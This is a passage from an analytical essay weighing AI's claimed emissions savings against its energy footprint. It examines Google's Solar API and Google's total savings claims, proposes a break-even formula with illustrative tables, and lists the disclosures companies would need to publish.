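Technology companies can make three objections. One is that both kinds of AI run on the same chips, in the same data centres. They often do, but their emissions can still be separated. If a weather model needs 1% of a data centre's computing time, a company could run it in a data centre one-hundredth the size. Demand for general-purpose AI may have made chips cheaper or better for everyone, which would benefit climate researchers. But that demand can also make chips scarce, and Joshi notes that data centres compete with the energy transition for money, batteries, wind turbines and solar panels.

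A better objection is that different uses of AI share research. A method invented for language models may later improve a weather forecast, and Google designs its models, chips and software together. Vahdat and colleagues define AI as this "full stack", developed "as a single unit", which would make it impossible to separate the helpful part. But the definition describes how Google organises its engineering and does not show that a solar map needs a chatbot. Google offered tools for planning rooftop solar panels years before ChatGPT appeared. Shared research may justify some spending on general-purpose models, but it is a weak reason to run billions of chatbot queries after researchers have published the method.

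The strongest objection is that general-purpose models are taking over specialised work. Google Earth AI, for example, uses Gemini to reason about the results of models that analyse satellite images. If a city uses it to decide where to plant trees or put solar panels, the same system causes both the saving and some of the emissions.

General-purpose models can now also do research and engineering work that they could not do when Microsoft published its guide in 2023. An engineer might ask one to rewrite the software that controls an office's heating. Any saving would appear in the building's gas bill, but the engineer would probably not report it as a saving from a chatbot, so an audit of published claims would miss it.

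Such a task could easily prevent more emissions than it causes. Google estimated that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. If the engineer's task takes 1,000 times as much, it uses 0.24 kWh and causes about 0.1 kg of emissions, assuming 0.4 kg per kWh of electricity. If the new software saves 1,000 kWh of gas, it prevents 200 kg of emissions, about 2,000 times what the task caused. One success in 2,000 attempts would therefore be enough to offset the emissions from all of them, not counting those from training the model and making the chips.

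This example shows that general-purpose AI can be worth using for energy work. It does not show how often people use it that way, and a model that writes software for an office can also write it for an oil company. As general-purpose models take on more specialised work, the distinction between "traditional" and "generative" AI will become less useful, and analysts will need to assess each use separately instead. Savings from designing heating controls, for example, cannot justify emissions from generating videos, even if the same model does both.

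If the two kinds of AI can be separated, critics also cannot cite the emissions from chatbots as a reason to stop using AI to forecast wind.

### Google's solar maps

Google's Solar API is a good test because its reported emissions saving is so large compared with the emissions from its computing. The service lets other companies' software request estimates of how much sunlight reaches a roof, which Google produces from aerial images using machine learning. Installers use the estimates to design and sell solar installations without visiting the house.

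According to Joshi, Google's 2025 environmental report put the emissions savings from installations in 2024 at 6 Mt, about 6,000 times the roughly 1,000 tonnes caused by running the service that year. Google (2025) explains how it arrived at the 6 Mt:

- It counted the American buildings for which somebody had used the Solar API and a local authority had issued a solar permit soon afterwards.
- It estimated the size of a typical installation in each state and how much electricity the panels would generate over 25 years.
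- It estimated the emissions this electricity would displace, by state and by hour.

The 6 Mt is therefore all the emissions the panels are expected to save over 25 years, including panels that households would have bought anyway. Joshi describes it as a reduction in 2024, but Google's figure for that year alone is 0.6 Mt, from panels installed since 2022.

Measuring what the tool has achieved requires an estimate of how many of the panels exist because of it. GHG Institute's *A reporting statement for corporate mitigation intervention impacts* (2026) calls this "consequential" accounting. Google has not published such an estimate. It reports that installers who use the service sell to more of the people who enquire, but some of those extra customers might otherwise have bought panels from a competitor.

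Joshi is right that the tool should not get credit for the whole 6 Mt, but a very small share of it would be enough to offset the tool's own emissions.

| What the tool might have done | Saving it caused (tonnes) | Saving ÷ computing emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Caused every installation | 6,000,000 | 6,000 |
| Caused one installation in 10 | 600,000 | 600 |
| Caused one installation in 100 | 60,000 | 60 |
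| Brought every installation forward by a month | About 20,000 | 20 |
| Caused one installation in 6,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The row for a one-month delay avoided assumes that the roof keeps its solar panels indefinitely, so the extra month of clean electricity is not offset by the panels being retired a month earlier. Using Google's one-year figure of 0.6 Mt, the tool would need to have caused about one tonne in 600 to break even, which is still a low threshold.

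The 1,000 tonnes covers the computing that ran the service but may leave out emissions from the aircraft that take the aerial photographs. If the true figure were ten times as high, one installation in 600 would be enough to offset it. Google's description also lists no deduction for the emissions from making the panels, and no independent body has verified the data. These gaps are unlikely to change the conclusion that the service saves more emissions than it causes.

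But the tool cannot justify Google's other computing, because it accounts for so little of the company's electricity use. At 0.4 kg per kWh, 1,000 tonnes of emissions corresponds to 2.5 million kWh of electricity. *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Google used 31 TWh in 2024 and 43 TWh in 2025. By this estimate, the solar service used about one part in 12,000 of Google's electricity in 2024. The increase the following year was nearly 5,000 times the service's use, so Google could have offered the service without any of that growth.

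The saving is also too small to cover Google's emissions. Even if fully credited, the 6 Mt saved over 25 years is about half of the 11.5 Mt that the company emitted in 2024.

### Google's total savings

Google makes a broader claim. Vahdat and colleagues write that five Google products together helped other people cut emissions by an estimated 26 Mt in 2024, more than twice Google's own emissions. For 2025, Google put the figure at 41 Mt, "roughly three times" its own emissions.

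The increase is hard to interpret because Google added products to the calculation, as Vodafone had done. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) lists nine: Google Earth, Nest thermostats, the Solar API, Ignite Energy Access, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, alternative route suggestions, Green Light (which adjusts the timing of traffic lights), a system that helps planes avoid forming contrails, and Waymo's driverless taxis. None is a chatbot, so the 41 Mt does not show whether general-purpose AI prevents at least as many emissions as it causes.

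Most of the 2024 total came from products that get less attention than the solar maps. Google's *Methodology for enabled emissions reductions* includes the Solar API in the total on the one-year basis, which is 0.6 Mt. Fuel-efficient routes add 2.7 Mt. The remaining 22.7 Mt, or 87%, must come from Google Earth Pro, Nest thermostats and Green Light. Google Earth helps developers plan wind and solar farms, so its share may raise the same question as the rooftop panels about how many would exist without it.

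The test is much harder for Google's total than for the solar maps. To cover the company's 2025 emissions, about a third of the 41 Mt would have to be savings that would not have happened without Google. That is possible, but showing it requires evidence for each product. Google's emissions also come from services such as video and search, so even if the savings covered all of its emissions, that would not justify any particular part of them.

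### A break-even test

A reader can apply the lessons of the older forecasts to a new one by adjusting its savings in four steps and then subtracting the footprint:

*Net = modelled saving × share adopted × measured-to-assumed saving × share credited × (1 − rebound) − footprint*

The share adopted is actual adoption divided by the adoption the forecaster assumed. If a forecast assumes that 60% of lorry fleets will use a tool and 30% do, the share is one half. The measured-to-assumed saving is what users save divided by what the forecaster assumed they would save. For smart meters, it would be 2% divided by McKinsey's 5%, or 0.4. The share credited is the part of the saving that would not have happened without AI.

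The IEA's potential saving of 1,400 Mt in 2035 can serve as an illustration. Suppose adoption, the saving per user and the credit each turn out to be half of what the figure implies, and rebound cancels 20% of what remains:

*1,400 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 140 Mt*

A tenth of the saving is left. None of these inputs is extreme compared with the earlier record, though they are not predictions.

The result then depends on which footprint is subtracted. The agency projects about 350 Mt of emissions from all data centres in 2035, which would turn the 140 Mt saving into a net increase of 210 Mt. But all the claims Joshi found in the agency's report concerned task-specific AI. If AI causes half of data-centre emissions, and task-specific AI uses a seventh of AI's energy, in line with the lowest ratio in Schneider Electric's scenarios, then task-specific AI would emit 25 Mt. Its net benefit would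 be 115 Mt.

The table shows how the result changes with the inputs, all of them illustrative.

| Adopted | Measured ÷ assumed | Credited | Rebound | Saving left (Mt) | After all data centres (Mt) | After task-specific AI only (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1,400 | +1,050 | +1,375 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 20% | 473 | +123 | +448 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 280 | −70 | +255 |
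| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 140 | −210 | +115 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 140 | −210 | +115 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 58% | 74 | −276 | +49 |

With a 20% rebound, the first three factors would need to average about 0.68 for the savings to cover the emissions of all data centres. The fifth row shows that a single large shortfall can reduce the savings as much as several moderate ones. If adoption reaches only a tenth of the assumed level, only 140 Mt of savings remains, even if the rest of the forecast is perfect. This may be the most realistic risk, because the IEA itself sees no momentum towards wide adoption.

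In every row, task-specific AI pays back its emissions. It would fail the test if rebound exceeded 100%.

General-purpose AI is left with a footprint of 150 Mt under the same assumptions. If only a tenth of its modelled savings were achieved, those savings would have to be 1,500 Mt to offset that footprint, which is more than the IEA's whole estimate. A technology with an enablement ratio of ten to one, such as GSMA claimed for mobile phones, would then just break even.

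The test should also subtract the emissions added by the use of AI, which the formula still leaves out. Hofmann (2026), in *AI Was Supposed to Cut Emissions*, reports a study finding that AI could raise emissions by making fossil fuel companies more productive. Freudenstein (2026), in *The truth behind AI’s climate claims*, argues that AI already does more to increase oil and gas production than to cut emissions. He works for AlgorithmWatch CH, which campaigns on the effects of automated systems. The size of these added emissions is as uncertain as that of the savings. In the illustration, 100 Mt of added emissions would reduce the net benefit from 115 Mt to 15 Mt.

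### Discounting the same thing twice

A sceptic can make almost any saving disappear by multiplying enough fractions, so each factor should correct a different error.

Adoption is the easiest factor to get wrong because the IEA's 1,400 Mt already assumes that some companies will not use the tools. In road freight, for example, it assumes 50 to 70% adoption. A critic who expects 30% should therefore multiply the saving by about a half, as in the lorry example. Multiplying by 0.3 would again deduct companies the IEA had already left out.

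Measured savings often already reflect some rebound. If researchers read gas meters a year after households install smart thermostats, the readings include any extra gas used to heat a spare room. Researchers then need to deduct only indirect and economy-wide rebound.

A trial with a control group also helps show how much of the savings to credit to AI. Suppose buildings with an AI controller cut their energy use by 12% and similar buildings without one cut theirs by 4%. The difference of 8 percentage points is the controller's effect. It already excludes improvements that were coming anyway, so halving it to account for them would be a mistake.

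Companies may also have already discounted the savings they report. Google says it sometimes weights a saving by how much its product contributed. An outsider who did not know this might halve a number that Google had already halved.

The adoption rate and the average saving per adopter can also be related. Suppose a tool could save 10 tonnes at each of five factories and 2 tonnes at each of five others, or 60 tonnes in total. If half the factories adopt it, multiplying the total by a half gives 30 tonnes. But the factories with the most to gain are likely to adopt first, and those five would save 50 tonnes. For the same reason, a critic who uses the average saving across all factories will underestimate the benefit if only the best candidates have bought the tool.

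### What a company would have to publish

To replace the illustrative numbers with real ones, outsiders would need the following from a company that claims a net benefit:

- the electricity use and emissions of its AI computing, including training and chip manufacture, with separate figures for general-purpose models and for each tool that it says saves emissions
- the number of customers who use each tool, and how much energy they used before
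- the measured saving compared with similar customers who did not have the tool, including the results of customers who gave up on it
- its evidence on what customers would otherwise have bought or done
- customers' total output, travel or energy use afterwards, which would show some of the rebound
- the large uses of its products that raise emissions, such as oil production
- any discounts it has already applied, and the total for the same list of products each year.

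Companies have published little of this, even about their own computing. Joshi found that Google, Microsoft and Meta had named AI as a main reason for their growing energy use, but none had disclosed how much of the growth it caused. Google's estimate for a single text prompt shows that the company can measure such things. Joshi (2026) writes in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has never disclosed any energy or emissions data. St. John (2026) reports in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative in June 2026, under which companies would measure and disclose their impact. This would help measure the footprint, but not the savings that companies set against it.

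Outside checks are also limited. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, published a review letter with its data for 2025. The reviewers covered a listed set of environmental figures and expressed no conclusion on the rest of the environmental report. Companies should state whether a reviewer has checked their savings as well as their emissions.

Measuring the savings is harder, but Google has shown that it can run a trial with a control group, which gives much better evidence than a customer's testimonial. It worked with American Airlines to predict where planes would form contrails, the streaks of cloud that trap heat, and tested the forecasts on 2,400 transatlantic flights. Vahdat and colleagues report that flights that followed the avoidance plans formed contrails 62% less often than the control group. However, the 62% covers only flights that followed the plans. If an airline drew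 up plans for 1,000 flights and 200 followed them, the reduction across all 1,000 would be about 12%.

Google could test the solar maps in a similar way. It has been adding data for 125 million buildings in 23 countries, including India and Malaysia. If it released the data in randomly chosen districts first and in others a year later, researchers could compare how many households installed panels in the two groups. Suppose 1,010 households did so in the districts with the data and 1,000 in an equal number of similar districts without it. If the difference was too large to be explained by chance, Google could credit the tool with about 1% of the panels' savings instead of reporting all of them.
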